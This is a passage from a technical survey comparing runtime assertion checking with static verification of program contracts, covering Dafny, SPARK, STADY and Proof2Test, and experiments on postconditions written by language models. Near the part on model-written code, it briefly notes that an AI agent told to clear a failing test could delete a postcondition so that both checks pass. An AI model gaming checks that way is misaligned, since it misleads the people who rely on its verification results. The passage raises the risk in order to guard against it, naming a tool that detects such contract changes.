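ESC/Java2 also couldn't prove that 1.0 + 1.0 equals 2.0, because its rules for floating-point numbers were too weak. It couldn't prove that 2,000,000 + 2,000,000 equals 4,000,000 either, because it treated integers above a million as symbols with a known order but unknown values. This was a precaution against overflow inside the prover.

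Later tools dropped most of these compromises. OpenJML can check loop invariants, termination and every assignment against the frame condition, and by default it reports possible overflow in code. Dafny checks the same properties. Its ordinary integers are unbounded, and for bounded types it requires a proof that each result stays within the bounds. It also counts a timeout as a failure to verify. Verus requires loop invariants and checks Rust's machine integers for overflow, while Rust's own rules on modifying data enforce much of what a frame condition would specify.

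Most of the remaining gaps come from code and assumptions that the proof does not cover. Dafny verifies only the Dafny part of a program that also contains other code. Its verifier also accepts a lemma (a helper theorem in the source) that has no proof, and only the compiler reports an error. Dafny's manual therefore counts a program as verified only if it contains no unproven assumptions, which the `dafny audit` command helps find.

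### Turning a compromise into a test

A tool that makes compromises is much more useful if it records them. *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2012) gives an example in C#, slightly simplified here. A `Cell` is an object that holds one number.

```
// requires  c.value != 0 && d.value != 0
// ensures   result < 0
int foo(Cell c, Cell d) {
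    if ((c.value > 0) == (d.value > 0))
        c.value = -1 * c.value;
    return c.value * d.value;
}
```

The function flips one sign if the two signs agree, so the product should be negative. It has two faults. If `c` and `d` are the same object, holding 5, then flipping one flips both, and the result is 25. If they hold 65,536 and −65,536, the product is −2^32, which wraps around to 0 in 32 bits.

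Clousot, a static checker for C#, reported neither fault, because it assumed that the arguments were different objects and that arithmetic never overflowed. Pex, a tool that generates tests by analysing the branches in a program, found the first fault but not the second. No branch in the code depends on whether a multiplication overflows, so the analysis did not lead Pex to try large numbers.

Christakis and colleagues had the static checker write its assumptions into the program. The postcondition then became a weaker runtime check:

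(c and d are different objects, and neither multiplication overflowed) or result < 0

If the assumptions hold, the static proof already covers the case and the check passes. If one fails, the check tests the original postcondition. The recorded assumptions also gave Pex new branches to explore, and it found both faults. This method handles only the compromises that a tool's designers know about, so the recorded assumptions would not include a bug in the static checker.

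### Clauses that cannot run

Some contracts need a "for every" clause over an infinite set, which no runtime checker can test in full. Kosmatov and colleagues mention a card-game problem from a 2014 verification competition. Its contract has to cover infinitely many sequences of cards. SPARK cannot express that contract because its quantifiers ("for every", "there is") must range over finite sets.

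Tools differ in how they handle clauses that can't be executed. SPARK and E-ACSL restrict the contract language. OpenJML accepts a wider one, and its *JML Tutorial* warns that the runtime checker ignores some of the clauses it can't execute. An ignored clause will pass every test, so a tester who sees no violations should check which clauses ran.

Axioms cause similar trouble. An axiom is a statement that the prover takes as true, often to define a mathematical function. E-ACSL doesn't support functions defined this way, because an axiom describes a result without giving a method for computing it. OpenJML's static checker assumes axioms are true without checking them.

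A wrong axiom can introduce a contradiction, and every proof then succeeds, as with a contract that contradicts itself. Kosmatov and colleagues give the example of division, defined by the rule that y × div(x, y) = x whenever y is not zero. If somebody forgets the condition on y, setting x = 1 and y = 0 gives 0 × div(1, 0) = 1, so 0 = 1. Some tools look for such contradictions by having the prover try to derive "false". If it succeeds, the axioms are inconsistent, but if it fails, they may still be inconsistent.

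Ghost code can sometimes make a clause executable. It consists of variables and statements that exist only for the contract, and a compiler can remove them without changing what the program does. The example from Kosmatov and colleagues is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, here in Python notation:

```
def gcd(x, y):
    # requires  x >= 0 and y >= 0
    # ensures   there are integers a, b with
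    #           a * (first x) + b * (first y) == result
    x0, y0 = x, y                            # ghost
    a, b, c, d = 1, 0, 0, 1                  # ghost
    while y > 0:
        # invariant  a*x0 + b*y0 == x
        #            and c*x0 + d*y0 == y
        q = x // y                           # ghost
        x, y = y, x % y
        a, b, c, d = c, d, a - c*q, b - d*q  # ghost
    return x
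```

The postcondition requires that two integers exist but doesn't give their values. A runtime checker can't search through all the integers for them, and an SMT solver is also bad at finding them. The ghost code computes them as the loop runs. For 12 and 8, the loop ends with `a = 1` and `b = -1`, and 12 − 8 is 4, the greatest common divisor. With the ghost code, a runtime checker can test one equation, and a static checker can prove the invariant.

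Ghost code must not affect the real computation, or removing it would change the program's behavior. SPARK checks this statically. According to Kosmatov and colleagues, the tools for C did not do so in 2016, because two C pointers can refer to the same memory, which makes such interference hard to rule out.

SPARK and E-ACSL can both evaluate contracts with integers of any size at runtime. Real numbers are harder because no algorithm can decide in general whether two computable real numbers are equal, so a runtime checker has to approximate. Static provers handle the theory of real numbers fairly well.

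### Expressions without a value

Contracts can also contain errors of the kind that crash programs. In C, `*p` means the value stored at the address `p`. When `p` is not a valid address, the assertion `*p == *p` is still true in ACSL, the contract language for C, because every ACSL expression has some value, even if it is unknown, and any value equals itself. The runtime checker, E-ACSL, instead reports an error. Before evaluating `*p`, it tests whether the address is valid, using a library that tracks the memory the program has allocated. A static checker can therefore prove an assertion on which the runtime checker stops the program.

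The static reading suits provers, which rely on the rule in ordinary logic that the order of an "and" makes no difference. In Java, the order matters. `b != 0 && a / b > 1` is safe because Java skips the division when `b` is zero, but with the two halves swapped, the program crashes when `b` is zero. JML's designers kept the logical rule by giving `a / 0` an arbitrary, unknown value, as *How the Design of JML Accommodates Both Runtime Assertion Checking and Formal Verification* (Leavens, Cheon and colleagues, 2006) explains. A programmer who always writes the guard first never notices the difference between the static reading and Java's.

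JML's original runtime checker used the freedom to choose this unknown value. If part of an assertion caused an error, the checker gave that part a value that made the whole assertion false, if it could. Chalin and Rioux call this "demonic". If the checker couldn't execute a part, such as a comment in English, it gave that part a value that helped make the assertion true, which they call "angelic".

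The two rules can conflict. In an assertion of the form "(English comment) or not (x / 0 == y)", the checker counts the comment as true, so the whole assertion is true and the checker never reports the division by zero. Counting comments as true keeps the runtime checker from reporting a violation merely because it can't evaluate English, but here it also hides a real mistake in the contract.

More recent tools mostly treat an undefined expression in a contract as an error, as programmers expect. SPARK and Dafny generate a proof obligation that each expression in a contract is well defined. OpenJML has separate checks for null references, bad indexes and division by zero inside contracts.

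### Writes, loops and subclasses

Not every runtime checker tests frame conditions. The 2016 version of E-ACSL did not support them, although the static tools for C did, so a clean run with that version was no evidence that a function had left other data alone.

The contract itself may also write to memory. Java's `String` class stores a string's hash code the first time `hashCode` is called, so a contract that makes the first call changes the object. Such changes are usually harmless, but a check with side effects can hide a bug or create one. JML therefore allows only methods declared "pure" in contracts and checks that these methods change nothing. Leavens and colleagues found that this rule excluded the standard `equals` and `hashCode` methods, so they had to add separate methods for use in contracts. Eiffel relies on programmers to avoid side effects in assertions.

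A runtime checker can't tell that a loop will never end just by waiting, and an endless loop keeps the program from ever reaching the postcondition. But if the contract names the kind of decreasing number that a static checker uses to prove termination, the runtime checker can test it on every pass. The number has a lower limit and can't fall forever, so an endless loop must eventually fail the check. OpenJML's list of checks includes this one. Without such a clause, the runtime checker hangs along with the program.

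Inheritance can make the tools give different results for the same call. Suppose the `withdraw` method of a class `Account` requires the amount to be no more than the balance, while a subclass, `OverdraftAccount`, accepts any positive amount. This is allowed because a subclass may require less than its parent and guarantee more. Dafny checks this rule when one method overrides another.

Some code withdraws 200 from an account that holds 100. The variable is declared as `Account`, but the object is an `OverdraftAccount`. A static checker uses the declared type's contract and rejects the call. Runtime checkers have usually used the actual object's contract, so they report nothing. The call works today, but it would fail if somebody later passed in an ordinary account.

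JML requires every subclass to obey its parent's contract. Existing code often doesn't, and Leavens and colleagues suggest working around this by weakening the parent's contract until all its subclasses satisfy it. This removes the violations without changing the code, but the weaker contract guarantees less to callers.

### Assert, assume and expect

Dafny has three statements that look alike and divide the work between the two kinds of checking in different ways.

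| Statement | The verifier | The compiled program |
|---|---|---|
| `assert i > 0` | must prove it, then may use it | does not check it |
| `assume i > 0` | uses it without proof | does not check it |
| `expect i > 0` | uses it without proof | checks it and halts if it is false |

An `assume` is meant to be temporary. It lets a programmer work on one part of a proof and come back to the rest later. Dafny warns about each one unless the programmer marks it with `{:axiom}` to take responsibility for it. An experimental option, `--test-assumptions`, inserts runtime checks for unproven assumptions where it can compile them.

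An `expect` statement is useful for facts the verifier can't prove, such as the behaviour of a library in another language. Dafny's manual gives the example of an external method `Random(n)` that should return a natural number below `n`. Since Dafny can't see the method's code, the programmer writes a wrapper that calls it and checks the result `r` with `expect r < n`. Dafny can then prove the wrapper's postcondition, `r < n`, and the program halts if the library ever returns a value of `n` or more.

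The first attempt at this three-line contract for a random number generator still has two holes, which the manual points out. Dafny assumes, without checking, that the external result is not negative, because the declared type rules out negative numbers. If `n` is zero, no natural number is below it, so the wrapper also needs a precondition.

The order of `assert` and `expect` also matters. If `assert P` comes before `expect P`, Dafny proves P and then tests it in the compiled program, so a failure at runtime exposes a compiler bug. If `expect P` comes first, the verifier assumes P, and the `assert` after it succeeds automatically. When Dafny cannot prove an `assert`, it reports the failure but by default assumes the assertion holds from there on, so later assertions may pass only because of the failed one.

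Ada's `Assume` is much closer to Dafny's `expect` than to Dafny's `assume`. According to Sourceware's *Pragma Assume*, a page of documentation for the GNU Ada compiler, it has the same runtime effect as `Assert`, except that a separate switch turns it off. It is meant for facts about the environment, such as the size of a number type.

### One meaning for both tools

Combining the tools is safe only if a clause means the same in both. If a proof about `bucket` assumes that `abs` satisfies its postcondition, a runtime check can support the proof only by testing the same condition that the prover used.

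JML and SPARK both started from contracts that could run, and static checking had to adapt to them. JML took Java's expressions and added a few operators, such as "for every", partly because programmers had objected to the mathematical notation of earlier contract languages. It also originally kept Java's wrap-around integers in contracts, and Leavens and colleagues report that this made some published contracts contradict themselves. For C, tool designers instead built ACSL for proof and later defined E-ACSL as the part of it that could run.

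SPARK 2014 has come closest to giving contracts the same meaning in testing and in proof. Its designers banned side effects in contract functions, restricted quantifiers to finite ranges and required a proof that every contract expression is well defined. SPARK also forbade pointers at the time, which made all of this much easier. A team can therefore prove one function and test the functions around it against the same contracts. If a proof fails, they can run the contract and look for an input that breaks it. However, the restrictions make some useful contracts impossible to write.

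Even when both checkers interpret assertions the same way, the compiled program may not behave as the verified source does. Dafny can reason about arrays of any length, for instance, but some of its target languages limit arrays to about two billion elements. *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny* describes DTest, which generates tests to compare the compiled program's behaviour with the behaviour that Dafny verified.

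### What the contract leaves out

Both checkers miss behaviour that no clause mentions, but a verifier can help locate it. After a successful proof, the solver can report which facts the proof used, and Dafny maps these back to lines of the program. If the proof did not use a statement, someone could change that statement arbitrarily and the program would still verify (Dafny, 2023). *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* applies the method to a large body of real Dafny code and reports useful warnings with reasonable overhead.

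The method finds code that the contract does not constrain at all, but it doesn't show whether the contract constrains the rest tightly enough. For example, in the `maximum` function that always returns 0, the proof of `result >= 0` uses the line `return 0`, so the report would not mark that line as a gap.

Running time and memory use usually fall outside the contract too. A programmer can add a ghost variable that counts steps and limit it in the postcondition, and either kind of checker can then enforce that limit. But a step count doesn't give the running time in seconds, and runtime checks slow the program down.

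Every row of the table below except the last assumes a valid contract that covers the fault. "Static verifier" means a tool like Dafny, used with loop invariants and no unproven assumptions beyond those named.

| Fault | Runtime checker | Static verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result on common inputs | catches it in ordinary tests | catches it, because the proof fails |
| Wrong result on rare inputs | catches it only if such an input occurs while the checks are on | catches it, because the proof covers every input |
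| Loop that never ends | catches it if the contract names a decreasing number and the tool checks it; otherwise hangs | catches it if the tool checks termination |
| Forbidden write | catches it during a run if the tool supports frame conditions | catches it if the tool checks the function's body against its frame condition |
| Library that breaks its contract | catches it when a bad result occurs and a check covers the call | misses it, because the proof trusts the library's contract |
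| Too slow, or out of memory | may crash or stall, but reports no violation unless a clause sets a limit | misses it unless the contract counts steps or memory |
| Behaviour the contract does not mention | misses it on every input | misses it, though a report on unused code may point to it |

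## Experiments that ran both checks on the same programs

To measure how often a checker misses faults, researchers have to run a static checker and runtime checks on the same programs with the same contracts. Few have done so, and those who did used small programs written by people. Most of them wanted to help programmers understand failed proofs rather than compare the two tools, so their figures are easy to misread.

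### Three reasons why a proof fails

A failed runtime check comes with an input on which the program and its contract conflict, while a failed proof may come with only the name of a clause. In *Your Proof Fails?* (2015), Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues divided the possible causes of a failed proof into a mismatch between the code and its contract, a weak contract on a called function or loop, and the limits of the prover.

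Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues (2018), in *How Testing Helps to Diagnose Proof Failures*, illustrate mismatches and weak contracts with two C functions that change a shared number `x`:

```
// ensures  x >= old x + 1      changes  x
void g() { x = x + 1; }

// ensures  x >= old x + 2      changes  x
void f() { g(); }
```

The prover verifies `g` but not `f`. If `x` starts at 0, `f` leaves it at 1, but its postcondition requires at least 2, so a runtime check of the postcondition fails on the first call. The error could be in the code or the contract, because the programmer may have meant to call `g` twice or to write a weaker postcondition.

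If we change the body of `g` to `x = x + 2`, `f` satisfies its contract on every input, ignoring overflow, and a runtime checker reports nothing. The proof of `f` still fails at the same clause, as the proof about `sort` and its bag did, because the contract of `g` allows an increase of 1.

To show the limits of the prover, Petiot and colleagues use a program that works on arrays whose first element is 0 and whose other elements are each at most one greater than the element before. No element can then exceed its index, so adding 1 to an element can't overflow. Proving this takes induction, which their prover does not do by itself. Unless the programmer states the fact as a lemma, the proof fails even though the code is right and the contracts are strong enough.

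Loops have contracts too, in the form of their invariants, and these are especially easy to leave too weak. The 2018 study includes a program that finds the largest whole number whose square is at most `n`, here in Python notation:

```
def sqrt(n):
    # requires   0 <= n <= 10000
    # ensures    result*result <= n < (result+1)*(result+1)
    r = n
    y = n * n
    z = -2*n + 1
    while y > n:
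        # invariant   0 <= r <= n and y == r*r
        #             and n < (r+1)*(r+1) and z == -2*r + 1
        # decreases   r
        y = y + z
        z = z + 2
        r = r - 1
    return r
```

The prover verifies this version. Each row below makes one change to it.

| Change | Prover | Runtime checks | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop test becomes `y > n + 1` | cannot prove the postcondition | report a violation for `n = 3`, where the result is 2 instead of 1 | the code |
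| `decreases r` becomes `decreases r - n` | cannot prove that the number stays at or above zero | report a violation on the second pass for `n = 3` | the contract |
| Invariant loses `n < (r+1)*(r+1)` | cannot prove the postcondition | report nothing on any input | the invariant is too weak |
| Invariant loses `z == -2*r + 1` | cannot prove that a pass preserves the invariant | report nothing on any input | the invariant is too weak |

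Only one of the four failed proofs is due to a fault in the code. A reader could not tell which one from the prover's messages alone, because two of the rows fail at the same postcondition.

### Using tests to find the cause

Petiot and colleagues built STADY, a tool that separates these cases automatically. It works inside Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, and starts when Frama-C's deductive verifier fails to prove something.

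STADY first compiles the contracts into runtime checks. It then searches for an input that makes a check fail, using PathCrawler, a test generator that works out which inputs lead down each path through the program. A failed check shows that the code doesn't match its contracts.

If STADY finds none, it replaces a called function or loop with a stand-in that can set the variables it may change to any values the contract allows. In the second version of `f`, the stand-in for `g` can raise `x` from 0 to 1, which breaks the postcondition of `f`. From the same start, the real program raises `x` to 2 and satisfies the postcondition, so the contract of `g` is too weak.

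STADY first tries the stand-ins one at a time, because this identifies the contract to strengthen, and then all together. Suppose three functions each add 2 to `x`, but their contracts guarantee an increase of only 1 or more, and their caller's contract requires an increase of at least 5. With a stand-in for one function, the smallest possible increase is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, which is enough. With stand-ins for all three, it is 3, which violates the caller's contract and shows that the three contracts are too weak.

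If STADY tries every path in both steps and finds nothing, the proof failed because of the prover's limits. Programs with loops usually have too many paths to try them all, but the user can restrict the tests to small inputs, such as arrays of fewer than five elements. If those tests find nothing, the prover's limits are the likely cause, though a longer array might still violate the contract.

To evaluate the tool, Petiot and colleagues took 20 C programs that work on arrays. Each had a full contract and was 35 to 100 lines long, including annotations. They made mutants by changing one thing at a time in the code or the contract, such as swapping an operator, negating a condition, or deleting part of a postcondition or loop invariant. They did not change the precondition of the function under test. The 2018 study added six programs, some with nested loops, and more kinds of change.

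| | Petiot and colleagues, 2015 | Petiot and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants | 928 | 2,036 |
| Prover succeeded | 80 | 462 |
| Prover failed | 848 | 1,574 |
| First step found a mismatch | 776 | 1,347 |
| Second step found a counterexample | 48 | 157 |
| No explanation found | 24 | 70 |

In the 2015 experiment, the first step explained 91.5% of the failed proofs, and both steps together explained 97.2%. The 48 counterexamples from the second step revealed both weak contracts and mismatches that the first step had missed. Half of the 24 unexplained failures came from a single program. They may be due to the prover's limits, to clauses that STADY didn't support, or to test generation running out of time.

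Runtime checks can therefore expose most single-edit mistakes in small array functions if a good test generator supplies the inputs. The generator had only five seconds per session and followed at most four consecutive passes through a loop.

The 2018 study also reports a fault that nobody had planted. Other researchers had found an error in the sorting routine of Java's standard library while trying to prove it correct. STADY, run on a partial C version of that routine, produced a concrete input that violated two of the postconditions the prover had failed to prove.

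### Why these are not false alarm rates

The 2015 figures don't show that, for code in general, at least nine in ten static checker warnings are correct.

All 928 programs contained a deliberate change, so genuine mismatches were bound to be common. The share of failed proofs caused by faulty code depends on how much of the code is faulty. Suppose a model writes 1,000 functions, 50 of them wrong, and the prover fails on all 50 and on a fifth of the correct ones. Only about one in five of the 240 failures would then be due to faulty code.

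The prover had also already verified the original programs, whose authors had supplied whatever invariants and lemmas it needed. This removed most causes of proof failure on correct code before the experiment began. Petiot and colleagues say that they did not investigate prover limits sufficiently and that doing so would probably require an experiment without mutants.

The 776 mismatches include false alarms as well as faults in code. Some mutants had correct code and a damaged contract, for instance with a `<=` changed to another comparison. An error reported for such a mutant is a false alarm, but it counts as a mismatch. The published totals do not separate false alarms from real faults.

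The experiment provides even less evidence about missed faults, because when the prover accepted a mutant, Petiot and colleagues classified it as correct and did not test it further. Testing would not have exposed a mutant whose postcondition had only lost a clause, since both checkers normally accept a weakened contract. The share of mutants that the prover accepted rose from 9% in 2015 to 23% in 2018, when the mutations included leaving out parts of clauses. Weakened contracts may account for some of that rise.

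### Testing what the static checker assumed

STADY uses tests to explain failed proofs. Tests can also check the assumptions behind a partly successful proof. In the method of Christakis and colleagues, the static checker writes these assumptions into the program. They tried the method on the two-cell example and several other programs, using the test generator Pex and versions of Dafny's verifier altered to make the same compromises as older tools.

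One of these programs adds the squares of the whole numbers between two limits, with an invariant that the total never falls below the first square. A verifier that ignored overflow accepted it. Without the recorded assumptions, Pex generated five failing tests, but in all of them the overflow happened before the loop began. It found no overflow inside the loop because, after several passes, the conditions on the inputs became too complicated for its solver. The recorded assumptions gave Pex more branches to cover, and it then found an input for which the total overflows inside the loop.

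In another program, a student rates a teacher, and the contract requires the student's own grades to stay the same. This fails for a teaching assistant who is registered as their own teacher. Clousot, the static checker for C#, missed the error because it assumed that the student and the teacher were different objects. Nothing directed Pex to generate such a case until it was given that assumption to test.

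Christakis and colleagues also measured how much a partial proof can reduce testing. They wrote a list class of about 270 lines in Dafny and allowed two hours to verify it, after which three methods still lacked a complete proof. Testing only those methods took 66% fewer tests than Pex generated for the whole class. With the verifier that ignored overflow, the reduction fell to 58%, because the method that computes the list's length also needed tests. They did not compare the number of faults found. Experiments on a handful of small programs also can't establish how often the approach would find something new in ordinary code.

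Other tools have used tests to check a static checker's warnings. According to Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, Check 'n' Crash did this for ESC/Java, and DyTa combined Clousot with Pex to reduce false alarms. *Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions*, another paper by the same three researchers, describes how to steer test generation toward the runs that a static checker has left unverified.

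In *Usable Verification of Object-Oriented Programs by Combining Static and Dynamic Techniques* (2011), Tschannen, Furia and colleagues combined Eiffel's static verifier, AutoProof, with its testing tool, AutoTest. AutoTest can check a routine that calls precompiled C code, which AutoProof can't analyse, and AutoProof can check a routine that can't run yet because it has a contract but no body.

### Turning a failed proof into a test

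Proof2Test converts a solver's counterexample into an executable Eiffel test. This gives a more direct comparison, because both tools examine the same input. In *A failed proof can yield a useful test*, Huang and Meyer (2022) planted one error at a time in nine correct programs to get 49 faulty versions. The errors included swapping a plus for a minus, reordering two statements and removing a clause from a contract. In each version AutoProof failed to prove one assertion, and Proof2Test generated one test from that failure. With runtime checks on, 37 of the tests failed and 12 passed.

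Huang and Meyer attribute all 12 passing tests to incomplete contracts. In their bank account class, for example, the contract of `deposit` guarantees only that the balance will increase. The method `transfer` calls `deposit`, and its contract specifies that the receiving account's balance will increase by exactly the amount sent. The proof of `transfer` fails because the contract of `deposit` doesn't guarantee that exact increase. But the body of `deposit` adds exactly the right amount, so a test that transfers 6 passes.

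Another failed proof about `transfer` revealed a real problem. If an account transfers money to itself, the withdrawal and the deposit cancel out, which violates the postcondition that the balance falls by the amount sent. The generated test therefore fails. Huang and Meyer suggest adding a precondition that the two accounts differ.

In their 2026 review of this work, Huang and colleagues describe the tests that pass as a small proportion, but in the original experiment they were about a quarter. That figure depends on which errors the researchers planted, since removing a clause from a contract can easily produce a failed proof with a passing test.

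The review also reports how far Proof2Test can simplify its inputs. Of 125 simplified values, 108 lay between −2 and 2, and the simplification took fewer than four extra verifier runs on average.

### Where the inputs come from

STADY, Pex and Proof2Test all use a solver to choose inputs. An ordinary test suite would probably expose fewer faults with the same runtime checks.

A common alternative is a coverage-guided fuzzer, which makes many inputs by altering earlier ones and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. It may reach every branch of a function and still barely test the contract, because many of its inputs can break the precondition. Binary search, for example, requires a sorted array, so a wrong answer on an unsorted one is not a fault in the search. If a fuzzer picked ten different numbers in random order, the chance of their being sorted would be only 1 in 3,628,800.

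A runtime check of the precondition can filter out invalid inputs. AutoTest similarly treats a test as unresolved if it violates the precondition of the function under test. The inputs that remain after filtering are valid, but there may be few of them, and they may not reach every branch. STADY instead gives the precondition to its solver, which then generates only valid inputs.

Static verification can supply test inputs even for a correct program. Huang and colleagues describe a technique called Seeding Contradiction, which deliberately inserts faults so that proofs fail, then turns the failures into tests. These tests can reach every branch, and developers can keep them to catch mistakes in later versions.

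### Code written by language models

A search of arXiv papers from June 2025 onward found no experiment that ran both a runtime checker and a static checker on the same model-written code with the same contracts. Some experiments, such as NL2Contract, study the contracts that models write, and others test programs that a verifier has already accepted, but neither kind compares the two checkers.

Some studies could have used both tools but used only one. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) gave participants faulty Eiffel programs to repair with AutoProof but left out AutoTest, which was available in the same development environment. Code from language models also often comes without contracts, which *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) points to as a more basic obstacle to running both checks.

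The closest comparison checked contracts rather than code. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 13,716 Rust files with model-written contracts and proofs, covering 762 tasks. For each file that Verus accepted, they tested the contract on concrete inputs and outputs known to be right or wrong, and also tried to prove it equivalent to a reference contract. Of the accepted files, 23.6% failed the concrete tests. Verus could prove the contracts equivalent in only 63.2% of the files that passed.

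One example is a function that should return a shortest list from a collection. The model's contract required the result to have the right length but not to belong to the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the contract would accept [9].

The remaining 36.8% are not all bad contracts. Wang and colleagues stress that a failed proof of equivalence does not confirm a difference. The two contracts might differ only on inputs that the precondition excludes, or the reference might be wrong. After the team repaired one faulty reference, 10 of the 11 files that had failed against it turned out to be equivalent. STADY addresses the same difficulty when code, rather than a second contract, is checked against a contract.

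The three causes of failed proofs also apply to model-written code, because they depend on the code, the contracts and the prover, regardless of who wrote the code, but the percentages don't carry over. A mutant differs from a correct program by one small edit, whereas a model may misread the whole request and write the same mistake into the code and the contract, so that neither checker can detect it. The mutants were also made from programs whose contracts and invariants experts had refined until the proofs succeeded. If a model wrote the invariants, weak contracts would probably cause a larger share of the failures.

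A failing test is useful to somebody who hasn't read the code, because it identifies a specific input and the clause the program broke. But it doesn't show whether the code or the contract is wrong, and an AI agent told only to make the failure disappear can edit either. Deleting the postcondition of `sqrt` would make both checks pass. The workflow in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) guards against this with a tool that detects unintended changes to reviewed contracts. The workflow also tests invariants alongside the proof to find counterexamples.

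## Experiments with contracts written by language models

Researchers wrote the contracts for STADY and Proof2Test and had already verified them with a prover. A model that writes a contract from a comment or a user's request has much less to work from, and its contract may be invalid or weak. Most experiments have measured these errors by running the contracts. One experiment gave the contracts to a tool that searches for failing inputs, and the results changed greatly.

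Lahiri places the checkable statements that a model could write on a spectrum. Tests are at one end, and each fixes the answer for a single input. Contracts written as ordinary executable code come next, and they apply to any input the program receives. Contracts in languages like Dafny can also use quantifiers over infinite sets, and they need a static checker. Domain-specific languages are at the far end, where a description is complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from it. Lahiri regards these levels as complementary, since tests can expose a bad postcondition and a good postcondition can suggest the invariants for a proof. Nearly all the contracts below are ordinary executable code, which a tool can run or analyse.

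### Postconditions run against old bugs

An early method was nl2postcond, which Madeline Endres, Lahiri and two colleagues published in 2024. It prompts a model to turn a function's description into a postcondition, written as a single assertion. The usual test bed is Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects, with the code before and after each fix. By Lahiri's account, the postconditions caught about one in eight of these bugs, including some missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers likely contracts from recorded runs. That figure probably pools several models. *SpecProbe* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2026) reprints the results for single models: 35 of 525 bugs for GPT-4 and 19 for the open model StarChat.

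A single assertion at the end of a method can't refer to values from before the call. One Java method reads a quoted string and should move a position marker, `pos`, forward as it does so. The model planned to check that the position had increased, but wrote this:

`pos.getIndex() > pos.getIndex() - returnValue.length()`

Both sides of the assertion read the position after the call, so it only tests whether the returned text is non-empty. SpecProbe's format lets the model save values on entry, as a runtime checker does when it copies a list to check a frame condition. With this format, the model wrote `newIndex > oldIndex` and a check on the output's length, and the resulting assertion fails on the faulty version.

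Zhang and colleagues prompted language models for ten postconditions for each of 1,134 methods, covering 726 bugs. The input contained the method's comment and signature and an outline of the surrounding code. A bug counted as caught if at least one postcondition passed the tests on the fixed code and failed them on the faulty code. A small model that the team trained for the task caught 80 bugs (11%), GPT-4o caught 88, and GPT-5.5 caught 233 (32%). With the older single-assertion format, GPT-4o caught 57.

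However, each of these bugs already made a test fail, so the postconditions didn't have to find bugs that testing had missed. They mainly helped show where the fault was. For 76 of the 80 bugs, the failing test's error trace did not mention the faulty method. In one case, the function `distance` adds up squared differences in a 32-bit integer. The sum wraps around to a negative number, its square root is "not a number", and the program crashes four calls away in a different file. A postcondition requiring the distance to be at least zero fails as soon as `distance` returns.

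GPT-5.5's large lead may also not carry over to new code. On 29 bugs fixed in July 2025 or later, it caught four and the small model caught three. The narrower gap could be chance, given so few bugs, or the older bugs and their fixes may have been in GPT-5.5's training data.

The catch rate depended heavily on the kind of fault. The small model caught 14 of 37 bugs whose fix added a single return statement, and 28 of 100 in numerical code. It caught 42 of 515 bugs whose fix changed a branch or loop, and none of the 39 that involved input and output streams. The documentation mostly omitted the requirements that the stream bugs violated. For example, one `encode` method added a line break to empty input, but no comment specified that empty input should give empty output, so a model working from the description had no basis for a check.

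### Alarms on code with no known bug

The scoring used the fixed code to discard invalid postconditions. Someone checking new code has no fixed version, so they have to deal with the false alarms that invalid postconditions cause.

To see how common false alarms would be, Zhang and colleagues had their small model write postconditions for 500 randomly chosen methods that the bug fixes had not touched. Of the postconditions, 119 did not run, 287 passed and 94 failed. The researchers inspected all 94 failures and judged 84 (89%) to be false alarms, or 22% of the postconditions that ran. Of the other ten failures, three revealed clear contradictions between a comment and the code, and seven came from ambiguous or incomplete comments.

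The first number depends on the code as well as the model. These were mature projects whose methods mostly worked, so they had few real faults. Newly generated code may contain more faults, in which case a larger share of the alarms would be real. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the method on functions already suspected of being faulty, rather than on a whole codebase.

In a sample of invalid postconditions that compiled but failed on correct code, 73% were too strict because they required an exact return value where the method guaranteed only something weaker. One invalid postcondition contradicted the comment on its method, `toLocale`, which specifies that a null input returns null. The model's reasoning included this rule early on, but more than 3,000 tokens later the model wrote a postcondition that the result is never null.

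Larger models make fewer such mistakes. GPT-5.5's first postcondition held on the fixed code for 72% of methods, compared with 43% for the small model. In about a quarter of cases, GPT-5.5 still wrote a postcondition that compiled but did not hold on correct code.

### Contracts revised after feedback

A model can improve a contract if it receives feedback on how the contract performs. *SPECMIND* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gave the model Llama 4 Scout a function's code as well as its description and let it try out assertions. After each attempt, the model received feedback on whether the assertion held on the tests and whether it rejected a set of mutants.

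One function in the experiment returns the greatest integer in a list that occurs at least as many times as its own value, or -1 if there is none. For the list 2, 2, 3 the answer is 2. With nl2postcond, the model required only that the result be -1 or a positive member of the list. When it had to resubmit after each failure, it also required the result to occur often enough and to be the greatest such number. But all of these versions began with `return_value == -1 or`, so a function that always returned -1 would pass. When the model could experiment before submitting, it eventually added the missing condition that -1 is right only if no number in the list qualifies.

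On a benchmark of short Python problems, the share of functions with a postcondition that passed all tests rose from 73% to 99%, and the average share of mutants rejected rose from 36% to 90%. These same measures had guided the model's revisions, which makes the high scores less surprising.

Le and colleagues also ran a harder test on 384 faulty programs sampled from programming-contest entries, each paired with a correct one. With up to ten submissions, the new method wrote postconditions that separated 39.6% of the faulty programs from the correct ones, compared with 27.9% for ten independent runs of nl2postcond. The model had written these postconditions from the correct program, so the result applies to catching later mistakes in working code, not to checking a first draft, where the model might fit its contract to the fault.

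A contract can also make claims about the middle of a computation. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, asked models to insert assertions inside a given program, for example after a sort or at the end of a pass through a loop. In their example, a function merges overlapping intervals and must first sort them by starting point. Here are three assertions that a model might place after the sort:

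| Assertion | Effect |
|---|---|
| The list has zero or more elements | always true, so it catches nothing |
| No two intervals overlap | false on many correct runs, because the merging has not happened yet |
| Each interval starts no later than the next | true on every correct run, and false if the code sorts by end point instead |

Before any special training, the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.899 on syntax, the share of assertions that could run, and 0.63 on correctness, which measures how consistently the assertions held when the correct program ran. It scored 0.26 on completeness, the share of mutants the assertions rejected, counting only mutants whose change came before the assertion and could affect it. A typical assertion therefore missed about three-quarters of the faults it could have caught.

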